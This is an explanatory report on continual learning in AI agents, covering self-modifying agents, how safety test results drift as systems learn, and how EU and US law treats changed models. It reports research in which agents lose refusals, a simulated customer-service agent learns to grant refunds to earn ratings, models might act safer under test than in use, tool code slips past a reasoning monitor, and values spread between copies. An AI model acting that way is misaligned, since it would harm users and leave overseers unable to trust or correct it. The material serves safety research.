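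The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the agent gained a tool for editing part of a file without replacing all of it, and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model pick the best. The changes also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

The agents could not change the archive or how the program chose parents. They ran in a sandbox isolated from the host computer. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and did not deploy the agents.

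### Ouroboros and its 161-day deployment

Ouroboros, by contrast, changes itself while people are using it. Its code, prompts and tools are in a repository that records each set of changes as a commit. When the agent proposes a commit, a program runs fixed checks and takes a fingerprint of the change. A panel of AI models then reviews the change, and no person has to approve it. The program checks the fingerprint again to make sure the change wasn't altered during the review. If too few reviewers respond, the commit cannot get a clean pass.

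The owner chooses how much the agent may edit. The "light" mode blocks changes to the agent's own repository, "advanced" allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows changes to protected files after review. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers can miss the same problems as the agent.

The longest documented deployment is that of an agent called Hope, which had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had talked to about 3,600 people through channels such as Discord, email and voice calls. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. It made 1,085 self-modification commits, or nearly seven a day. A panel that reviewed changes recently blocked 63.5 percent of them, so the review wasn't a formality, though that figure doesn't show whether the panel blocked the right ones.

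In one case, people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. In another, its reviews of its own code kept failing because they contained more text than the model could take in. It rewrote the part of the review process that chooses which files to include.

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested frozen versions of Ouroboros, with self-modification turned off:

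| Test | Ouroboros | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 86.74% with Opus 5, after an audit | 83.8%, Claude Code with Fable 5 |
| OSWorld-Verified, computer use | 90.69% with Opus 5 | 90.19%, Intelligence-Indeed agent |
| Continual Learning Bench | 0.2301 with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.1960, the same model with its history in context |
| SWE-bench Pro, long software tasks | 58.2% | 59.4%, Codex with a matched model |
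| GAIA, research with tools | 78.2% with Sonnet 5 | 78.8%, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 |

The first three results were the best reported at the time. But the first row compares different models, so the lead may not come from the scaffold. In the last two rows, where the models match, Ouroboros scored about the same as scaffolds built by companies. Hope continued to change on a separate line of versions, so none of these scores measures the agent people were talking to.

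### MOSS and faults that text cannot reach

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that agents need to edit code because notes and prompts can only change what the model does. If the scaffold code sends a message to the wrong place or corrupts a saved session, better instructions won't fix it. Code also runs the same way each time, whereas a model may overlook an instruction, especially among weeks of notes.

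MOSS collects conversations that went badly, has a coding agent diagnose and repair the scaffold, and replays the failed tasks on the new version. It installs that version only if the user approves, then checks for up to 90 seconds that the software is running properly and restores the old version if it isn't.

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with four auditing tasks. The assistant often combined several lookups into one command, and the scaffold mixed up the results. MOSS added 177 lines of code, which blocked such commands and gave the model a hint about handling the output. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61. MOSS had used the same four tasks to find and check the repair, so the test doesn't show whether performance on other tasks improved or got worse. Cai and colleagues also didn't compare the repair with a prompt edit, which might have achieved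 part of the gain. The program gave the user's consent automatically for this test.

The five questions have different answers for these systems, even though the weights stay fixed in all of them.

| Question | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hope | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Code, prompts, tools and memories | The scaffold's code |
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely, in the archive | Until a later commit or a rollback | Until another update or a rollback |
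| Whom does it reach? | Only the researchers | Everyone who talks to Hope | Users of that installation |
| Who starts and approves it? | A program starts each round and admits agents that still work | The agent starts it; AI models review it | The user starts the repair and approves installation |
| What test comes first? | Coding tasks | Fixed checks and code review | Replays of the failed tasks |

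An agent often saves a simple note with even less process, perhaps without approval or a test. The note may affect one user or everyone who shares the store.

### Are better notes enough?

Some researchers expect agents like these to make weight updates largely unnecessary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats memory as the learning system and leaves the base model unchanged. One loop updates the stored knowledge, and another improves how the agent manages it. The limited size of the context window may not be a serious obstacle, because an agent with 500,000 spare tokens could add 1,000 tokens of notes a day for 500 days, and a newer model could then take over the notes.

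The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that agents can learn whole jobs this way. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once, then leaves notes for the next. He argues that no notes would let the last student play well on the first try, however long the line, because practice has to change the student's own brain. He expects the same to be true of many workplace skills. The example is most convincing for abilities that a model lacks, since a model that already writes good code may need only a note about a company's conventions.

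Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a mathematical version of the objection. Suppose a job requires combining any two of k concepts, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent has stored the answers for n pairs, and gets a share a of the others right. Its overall accuracy is

n/N + (1 − n/N)a

With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 0.6, the agent needs about 3,700 stored answers to reach 90 percent. With 200 concepts, it needs about 14,900. A model that learned the rule for combining concepts could need far fewer examples, because the number it needs depends on how complex the rule is. But the result assumes that the frozen model can't work out the rule from examples in its context. If it can, a rises to 0.9 and this advantage disappears.

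*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Agents faced a series of 25 kinds of grid puzzle, each repeated eight times with new inputs. Wrong answers and worked examples both added to an agent's penalty. The researchers measured how much an agent's learning reduced this penalty, compared with the same agent starting afresh every time.

| Agent | Saved on familiar kinds of puzzle | Saved on new kinds |
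|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to save and reuse programs | 74% | 7%, within the margin of error |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

Some of the failures came from poor scaffolds. GLM had saved a rule for every puzzle, but the scaffold loaded just six entries before the next puzzle was known, so the model received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. Expert instructions fixed much of this for familiar puzzles but not for new ones.

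This is fairly good evidence that training the weights helps more with new problems, at least for small models. It isn't decisive, because the trained model learned from a stronger teacher and part of its gain came from learning to operate the scaffold. Changes to code may also generalize better than notes do. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a test not used to develop it, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent.

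The best method probably depends on the task. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), prompt rewriting quickly improved answers to financial questions, but nearly all the gain vanished when the agent moved on to biology. In an email program, however, a written playbook raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines fast prompt evolution with slower training of the weights.

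### Reading, undoing and copying a change

Lessons stored in text and code are easier to inspect and remove than lessons stored in weights. Xu and colleagues consider this a good reason to use external memory in products, although they have doubts about how well it generalises.

| | Notes and prompts | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | Yes, but its effect depends on the model | Yes, with programming skill | Rarely; its effects usually show only in tests |
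| Can a person undo it? | By deleting or restoring the text | By returning to an earlier commit | By restoring a checkpoint, which also removes later learning |
| Can another agent use a copy? | Usually, even with a different model | Often, if its scaffold is compatible | Only with a compatible model |

These advantages shrink as the agent learns more. Hope's published memory files came to 227 megabytes, which would be about 38 million words if they were all plain English text. Deleting a note also leaves any later notes that the agent based on it. Because writing a note is easy, a malicious instruction on a web page can end up in memory and affect later sessions.

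### Rules about weights and rules about any lasting change

An article in Lawfare defines continual learning as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after training. A rule based on that definition would probably not cover any of the three systems in this part of the field, even though Hope could change its behaviour several times a day. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own model provider could switch to a more capable or less restricted model through a small configuration change. The rule could also miss this switch, because it involves no training and every model involved could still match its original hash.

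A rule covering any lasting change would catch these cases, but it would also catch an assistant's note that a user prefers answers in German. Requiring human approval for each such note would make ordinary memory impractical. The length of a change is a poor way to distinguish these cases from ordinary notes, because a long note may affect only one user, while one line in a shared prompt can affect all of them.

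The controls in Ouroboros suggest that humans need to make only some of the decisions. The agent can't control the stop command or the spending limit, so the operator keeps both without approving every commit. The review process is less secure, because in "pro" mode the agent can edit protected files if the AI panel agrees. The owner's choice of mode may therefore matter more than any single commit.

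## How safety tests go out of date when a system keeps learning

The decision to release a model rests largely on tests of how it behaves. If the system then keeps learning, by updating its weights or its notes, the results describe an earlier version. They may stay roughly accurate for a long time or become inaccurate within days, depending on how much the learning changes the tested behaviour. Researchers have begun to measure these changes, mostly in refusals of harmful requests, and have found large ones even when nobody was trying to cause them.

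### CodeBot's first six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay gives the example of CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After six months of ordinary use, these findings could be out of date.

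CodeBot might gain abilities that nobody meant to teach it, which the essay calls capability drift. For example, when security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, the updates make it better at exploiting them.

CodeBot might also refuse less often. Some users object to a refusal, for example by saying that a client has hired them to test its defences, and many of them are telling the truth. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who object have a good reason and five are planning an attack. If CodeBot then answers them all, all 100 are satisfied, so feedback based on satisfaction doesn't show that five of the answers were harmful. Cursor's reward had a similar gap when it did not penalise Composer for asking unnecessary questions.

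Finally, CodeBot might become more cautious in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and the essay suggests that a model could learn to recognise them. The same gap could open without recognition if the updates come from casual conversations, because refusals could weaken there and stay intact for questions that sound like a test. Repeating the original tests would then give reassuring results that no longer apply to most users. Frequent testing could make this worse if the model learns from every interaction, including the tests.

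In the essay's notation, the evaluators tested a model M, but users interact with later versions, M′, M″ and so on. A report on whether M could help someone build a biological weapon would still be correct about M but might not apply to those later versions. If one of them caused harm, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both were responsible.

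CodeBot is a thought experiment about a system whose weights change, and the essay contains no measurements. Later experiments have tested whether refusals weaken, both in systems that change their weights and in systems that change only their memory or tools.

### Changes to the weights

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which credits early work by Qi and colleagues, reports that compliance with harmful requests typically rises sharply and sometimes peaks after only 100 training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this weakening as a structural property of fine-tuning because it happens without malicious data.

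A system that learns continually goes through many such updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two models on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 harmless examples for each. Their safety score averages refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Checking only whether the training had worked would not have revealed the drop in safety. Llama's average score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues' own method, which steers updates away from safety-related directions in the weights, kept Llama's safety score at 85.2. Both models are small and old, so the size of the safety loss may not carry over to current ones.

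Safety can also decline when a model generates its own training tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They ran it for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

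In another of their tests, a model trained to operate a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. It had chosen its training tasks based on its recent failures.

More thorough testing before release would not fully solve this, because two models can give identical answers and still learn differently. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves a general version of this point. For example, a model with two weights might answer an input x with w₁ × w₂ × x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give the same answer to every input. Both versions are then trained to answer 2 for the input 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. After one step, the first version has the weights (1.1, 1.1) and answers 1.21, while the second has the weights (10.01, 1.1) and answers about 11.

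The paper containing that proof also describes language models that were made fragile on purpose. An altered version of Llama 3.2 answered 95.4 percent of a set of harmful requests safely before a harmless one-step update, but only 8.5 percent after it. The ordinary version stayed above 97 percent after the same update, whereas the models in the SafeAnchor study changed a great deal after training on thousands of examples. Nobody has shown that extreme fragility develops by accident, but an evaluator who can only ask a model questions has no certain way to rule it out.

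### Changes to memory

An agent can become less safe as it learns, even if its weights, and the safety training in them, stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which summarised useful strategies from its own work over three rounds of software repairs. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

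Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause. They gave seven models a memory that held only lessons from harmless tasks, such as finding information on a website, and then gave the agents harmful tasks. A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, so they also ran a control that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out when their memory grew as they worked.

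| Model | No memory | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to get something done and contained nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and the effect had not faded after 800 steps.

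Part of the increase reflects greater skill. Some agents had failed at harmful tasks because they formatted their commands badly, and the lessons fixed that. This accounted for 39 percent of Claude's newly unsafe cases in a simulated household, but only 9 percent in the browser. A safety test would go out of date whether an agent became more skilled or more willing to do harmful tasks, but the two changes would call for different remedies.

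Real users also make harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added some to the agents' tasks. Memories of carrying them out made the agents even less safe. Memories of refusing them largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An evaluator who tested the agent at round 50 would have passed it just before its behaviour changed. This was one simulation with very few test questions, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes happen.

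### Changes to tools and workflow

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of change in a simulated personal assistant. The assistant could revise its standing instructions, the way it managed memory, or its tools and skills, while the model's weights stayed fixed. It first worked on ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The researchers then turned learning off and gave new tasks to both this assistant and a copy that had not done this learning.

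The assistants that had learned completed 47.2 percent of the new tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. That contrast overstates the effect, because an automated search looked for tests that only the learning assistant would fail. Across all the test versions the search tried, the learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 percent) and the copies failed 833 (24 percent). This comparison is fairer, but it still comes from a search for failures, so it can't show how often failures occur in normal use.

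Tools caused failures most often, in 134 of 240 tests. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details from a document only when asked. For Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs linked to new instructions or memory procedures. It caught only 55 percent of those linked to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

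A useful change to an agent's workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let a program improve the way an agent wrote code, and the program settled on having the agent make three attempts and a model choose the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, because the choosing step favoured detailed answers over cautious ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also acquired a procedure that picks the best of several attempts, which would not look dangerous to someone reading the code.

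Harmful requests can also affect the skills an agent saves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except the agents' saved skills. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and save it as the team's standard. Someone who later asks for the standard scripts gets one that leaks their own settings.

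All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into new, harmless tasks. But all the agents used the same underlying model, and half of the tasks they learned from were malicious, so this tests contamination more than everyday use.

These results support the essay's concern about refusals and extend it to memory and tools, which the essay left out. The experiments did not measure whether a system learns dangerous skills like CodeBot's from ordinary use, or learns to act differently in tests. Better records would help with some of this, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can miss drift even when it records every update, because the standard for choosing updates may have changed too.

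### Testing the path a system might take

If the system that evaluators test will keep changing, they could try to find out where it is likely to go. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this in a position paper that contains no experiments of its own. They start from z_{s,t}, the system's full state at turn t of session s. After each turn, the state changes according to the input x, the system's output y and any feedback r. With U for the update rule, this is

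z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}, y_{s,t}, r_{s,t})

A system's outputs also partly determine what it learns from later. For example, a user who gets a helpful answer about security may ask a harder question next.

The full state is too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, b_{s,t}, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do. A simple profile for CodeBot might consist of its score on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities and the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. It might start at (20, 95) and reach (45, 70) after six months. The series of profiles over time is the system's trajectory.

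The first of the evaluators' two jobs would be to map the profiles a system could reach and estimate how likely each is. They would put many copies through long histories in a sandbox. Some histories would follow a script, some would involve simulated users who react to the system, and in others the system would choose what to do next. At intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test the copy and then let it continue. Switching learning off should also keep the copy from learning from its tests.

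The other job is to forecast how a particular system will change. A separate model, trained on the sandbox histories, would take the system's current state and the interactions expected next, and predict its profile h turns ahead, b_{s,t+h}. It should also flag when a system is becoming hard to predict. Shao and colleagues did a basic version of the mapping by taking measurements every ten steps, but they followed only a few paths and made no forecasts.

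Under this approach, the person who approves a release would see a range of ways the model is likely to develop, as well as one set of scores. They would in effect be approving the update rule along with the model.

### Two obstacles and five objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that the method could fail for two reasons. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially. If the gap between two copies doubled with every session, a gap of 0.1 percent of the possible range would cover the whole range after about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten sessions.

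The second is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends not to leave. The customer service agent may be an example, since each well-rated refund could add another memory in favour of refunds. If one user history in 10,000 leads to a harmful attractor, 1,000 sandbox runs have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. Among a million users, about 100 would have such a history. An attacker could also search for one.

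In both cases, it is much easier to show that the problem exists than to rule it out. Seeing two nearly identical copies diverge is enough to show sensitivity, but no number of runs without problems can prove that every other run would be fine.

They also answer five objections:

- **These obstacles may be unavoidable in any general-purpose system.** They accept that this is possible, but think only experiments can settle it.
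- **Thorough testing is already impossible, because users build new kinds of agents around a model.** They agree that evaluators need better methods for this, and see testing trajectories as one of them.
- **Output filters and similar monitors are enough.** They would keep the filters for clearly harmful outputs, but expect them to miss some new abilities or catch them too late.
- **Evaluators already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning models and trying to provoke them.** They reply that the aim is similar, but that current practice ignores what a particular system is experiencing in use.
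- **Researchers who study systems that learn one task after another already test them at every step.** They consider this impractical for a general system that learns separately from each user.

The last reply is persuasive for personal memory, where there may be millions of separate systems, but less persuasive for Composer, which has one current version at a time and is tested before each deployment. The reply to the first objection is the weakest support for the proposal, because it leaves open whether useful forecasts are possible.

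### Could ordinary use change a system's goals?

A system can become less likely to refuse requests without its goals changing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, argues that learning during use could also change a system's goals and values, and describes three ways this might happen. The argument is mostly theoretical. According to the post, the risk is much greater if updates are unlimited and hard to read, as changes to weights usually are.

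The first is that developers lose control over what the system learns from. They can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour during training, but a system in use learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward the wrong things. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time after years of billing by the hour. This route has the best support from experiments, since the customer service agent learned this kind of lesson from its ratings. But that agent may have learned only a bad habit about refunds.

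The second is reflection. A system that has to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these goals conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the others. It might go further and replace several values with one simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. The post calls this value systematization, a term it takes from Richard Ngo. A system without memory loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but one that saves it could act on it for months.

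One objection is that an agent can work out how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. According to the post, planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so the habit will exist. This habit is less certain to extend to the system's highest goals, though it might if the system meets unfamiliar situations or developers ask it to examine its values.

The third route is memetic spread, in which values pass between copies of a system through shared memories or updates. The post draws on an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Copies that want long-term influence have a reason to write their values into the shared memory and other copies don't, so those values could become more common over time even if they started out rare. Text is not always the safer option for this route, because an agent whose personality is stored in a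 few files is much easier to copy than a large model's weights.

### When safety training is no longer the last step

Developers currently give a model its safety training late in the process and then freeze the model, so later learning can't overwrite that training. The post calls this the last-mover advantage. If a system keeps learning, what it learns in use comes after its safety training and could overwrite it.

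Tests before release become less informative when a system keeps learning, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in a separate memory. Evaluators could give a model an artificial memory as large as a real one, but it would be much harder to imitate months of real work, in which each memory depends on what the agent did earlier. They could instead test the system regularly after release, though that would be expensive.

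Filtering pretraining data also becomes less useful when a system keeps learning. Developers can leave dangerous material out of pretraining so that a model never learns it, but a system that learns later could pick it up from its users. A malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete set of harmful training examples. Filtering might still help shape the model's early tendencies.

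The post suggests that developers could repeat some safety training every day before redeploying the system. It also predicts that companies will use agents with unlimited, unreadable updates mostly internally and release tested snapshots of them. A limit on public release would then apply to the snapshots, while the changing system would stay inside the company.

Continual learning could also make systems safer. The post lists four possible benefits:

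- Memories written in ordinary language would give monitors something to read besides an agent's actions and reasoning.
- Developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared.
- An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest.
- AI could do more of the research on AI safety.

These are as speculative as the risks. As the post acknowledges, a method that teaches new skills well may not correct values equally well. Das and colleagues' results also suggest that reading an agent's memory would not reveal faults in its tools.

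The sequence reports a survey of AI safety researchers about an earlier draft of its arguments. Ten people responded, but one asked for their answers not to be published, and some people skipped questions. Eight of nine expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this reflection to significantly change the goals of the first such agents able to do most of the world's jobs.

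Five of seven respondents gave a less than 50 percent chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought the first AI able to do most jobs would more likely than not learn continually. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. With so few respondents and so much disagreement, the survey is a poor guide to the probabilities. It does show that people who expect these systems to reconsider their goals don't necessarily expect the goals to change much.

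## What EU, California and New York law treats as a new or changed model

A law that puts duties on new AI models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new. The European Union's AI Act has one rule for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California's SB 53, which covers only the largest models, has its own rule.

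Not all of these rules bind companies yet. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

The EU has postponed its rules for sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies therefore do not yet have to follow the EU's most detailed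 rule on systems that keep learning, although it is already law.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

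Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition. A change made after the system goes on sale or into use is a substantial modification if:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the 2024 wording, contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point. The exception resembles the US medical device rules under which a regulator approves a model's future changes in advance.

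Under the 2024 wording, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without any outside body, for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, including recruitment. The provider must therefore stop and check at a defined point, but it doesn't usually need anyone else's permission.

### How precise the plan has to be

Schnurr works through a recruitment case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

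- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which makes the predictions noticeably more or less accurate.

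The second change is the closest to continual learning, and its status depends on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. If the provider promised that accuracy for each demographic group would stay within two percentage points of the tested figure, an inspector could check that after every round of retraining. But if the provider wrote only that the system would adapt to new applications, almost any result would fit the description.

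Schnurr notes that providers can strategically choose a broad initial assessment so that fewer later changes need a new one. He also argues that planned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. On that reading, the provider approves a method of updating and a range of acceptable results, and does not have to approve each update. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to make something similar possible by forecasting how a system will develop.

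But a provider can plan only for changes it can predict. A provider that monitored only its system's accuracy could miss a loss of safety like the one Guo and colleagues found, and the system would stay in service even though the law required a new assessment. The Act relies on monitoring after sale to catch such cases. According to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

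The Act also includes a duty to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence what it learns later. For example, the retailer's system might rank applicants from one district slightly too low. The retailer would then hire fewer of them, so the next training data would contain fewer successful employees from that district. Retraining could then push applicants from the district lower still, though each round might look routine by itself.

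### When one update affects several systems

Schnurr's second case is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate when advising on anaesthesia, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly using the third system's output.

The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, following a plan it declared in advance. The update makes the system more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a different group of patients. The anaesthesia and alarm systems may now receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested, so the alarm system could get worse without anyone changing it.

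The definition applies to one system at a time, so a company could comply at every step while the combination became less safe. The same problem could arise when several systems share a memory or, as in Irregular's experiment, a model.

### Notes and tools can count too

The high-risk rule covers changes to an AI system, so it can apply even when the model's weights stay the same. Schnurr suggests that regulators distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and the people responsible for it. His examples include new tools, agent scaffolding and revised prompts that enable new abilities. If a company used an agent like Hope to screen job applicants, an edit to the agent's own code could be a substantial modification even if its model's hash stayed the same.

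The Act's rule is harder to apply when nobody chose a sensitive purpose. A company might give its staff a general-purpose assistant that later becomes able to plan and use tools. If the assistant starts contributing to hiring decisions on its own, no person has clearly changed its intended purpose. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to this situation because it depends on someone choosing how to deploy the system.

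The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026. He recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those the EU already has for medical software.

He also draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. This would make reassessment much cheaper for a new tool with a limited function. It would help less with an update to all the weights, since the company may not know which behaviours the update affected.

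### One continuous life for a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely treat an updated model as the same model if the original provider made the update. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes anything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. By this definition, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was the same model that OpenAI launched in May 2024.

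An update therefore does not restart the provider's duties, but many of them are ongoing. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The European Commission suggests combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". It doesn't define a key decision. Cursor's staff clearly make one when they rewrite the reward, but an automatic deployment every five hours may not qualify. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, covers when a provider should update its safety report.

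A provider should also estimate a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and notify the European Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass the threshold. It can begin the run without the Commission's approval.

Internal use alone can bring a model under these rules. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A changing model that reviews all the code for a company's product might qualify. It is less clear whether a changing model used only for research on the next model would.

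These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

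The European Commission reasons that this much extra training should change a model noticeably, in ways its original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the new training data, generally cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

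Cursor is one such modifier, because it built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Whether Cursor became a provider under the guidelines would depend on how much computing power it used compared with Moonshot, and could also depend on whether each round of real-time training counts separately. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer is the modifier. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

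### What counts as training compute

For many language models, the guidelines estimate the number of training operations, C, as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. An update of 10^22 operations would use about 17 billion.

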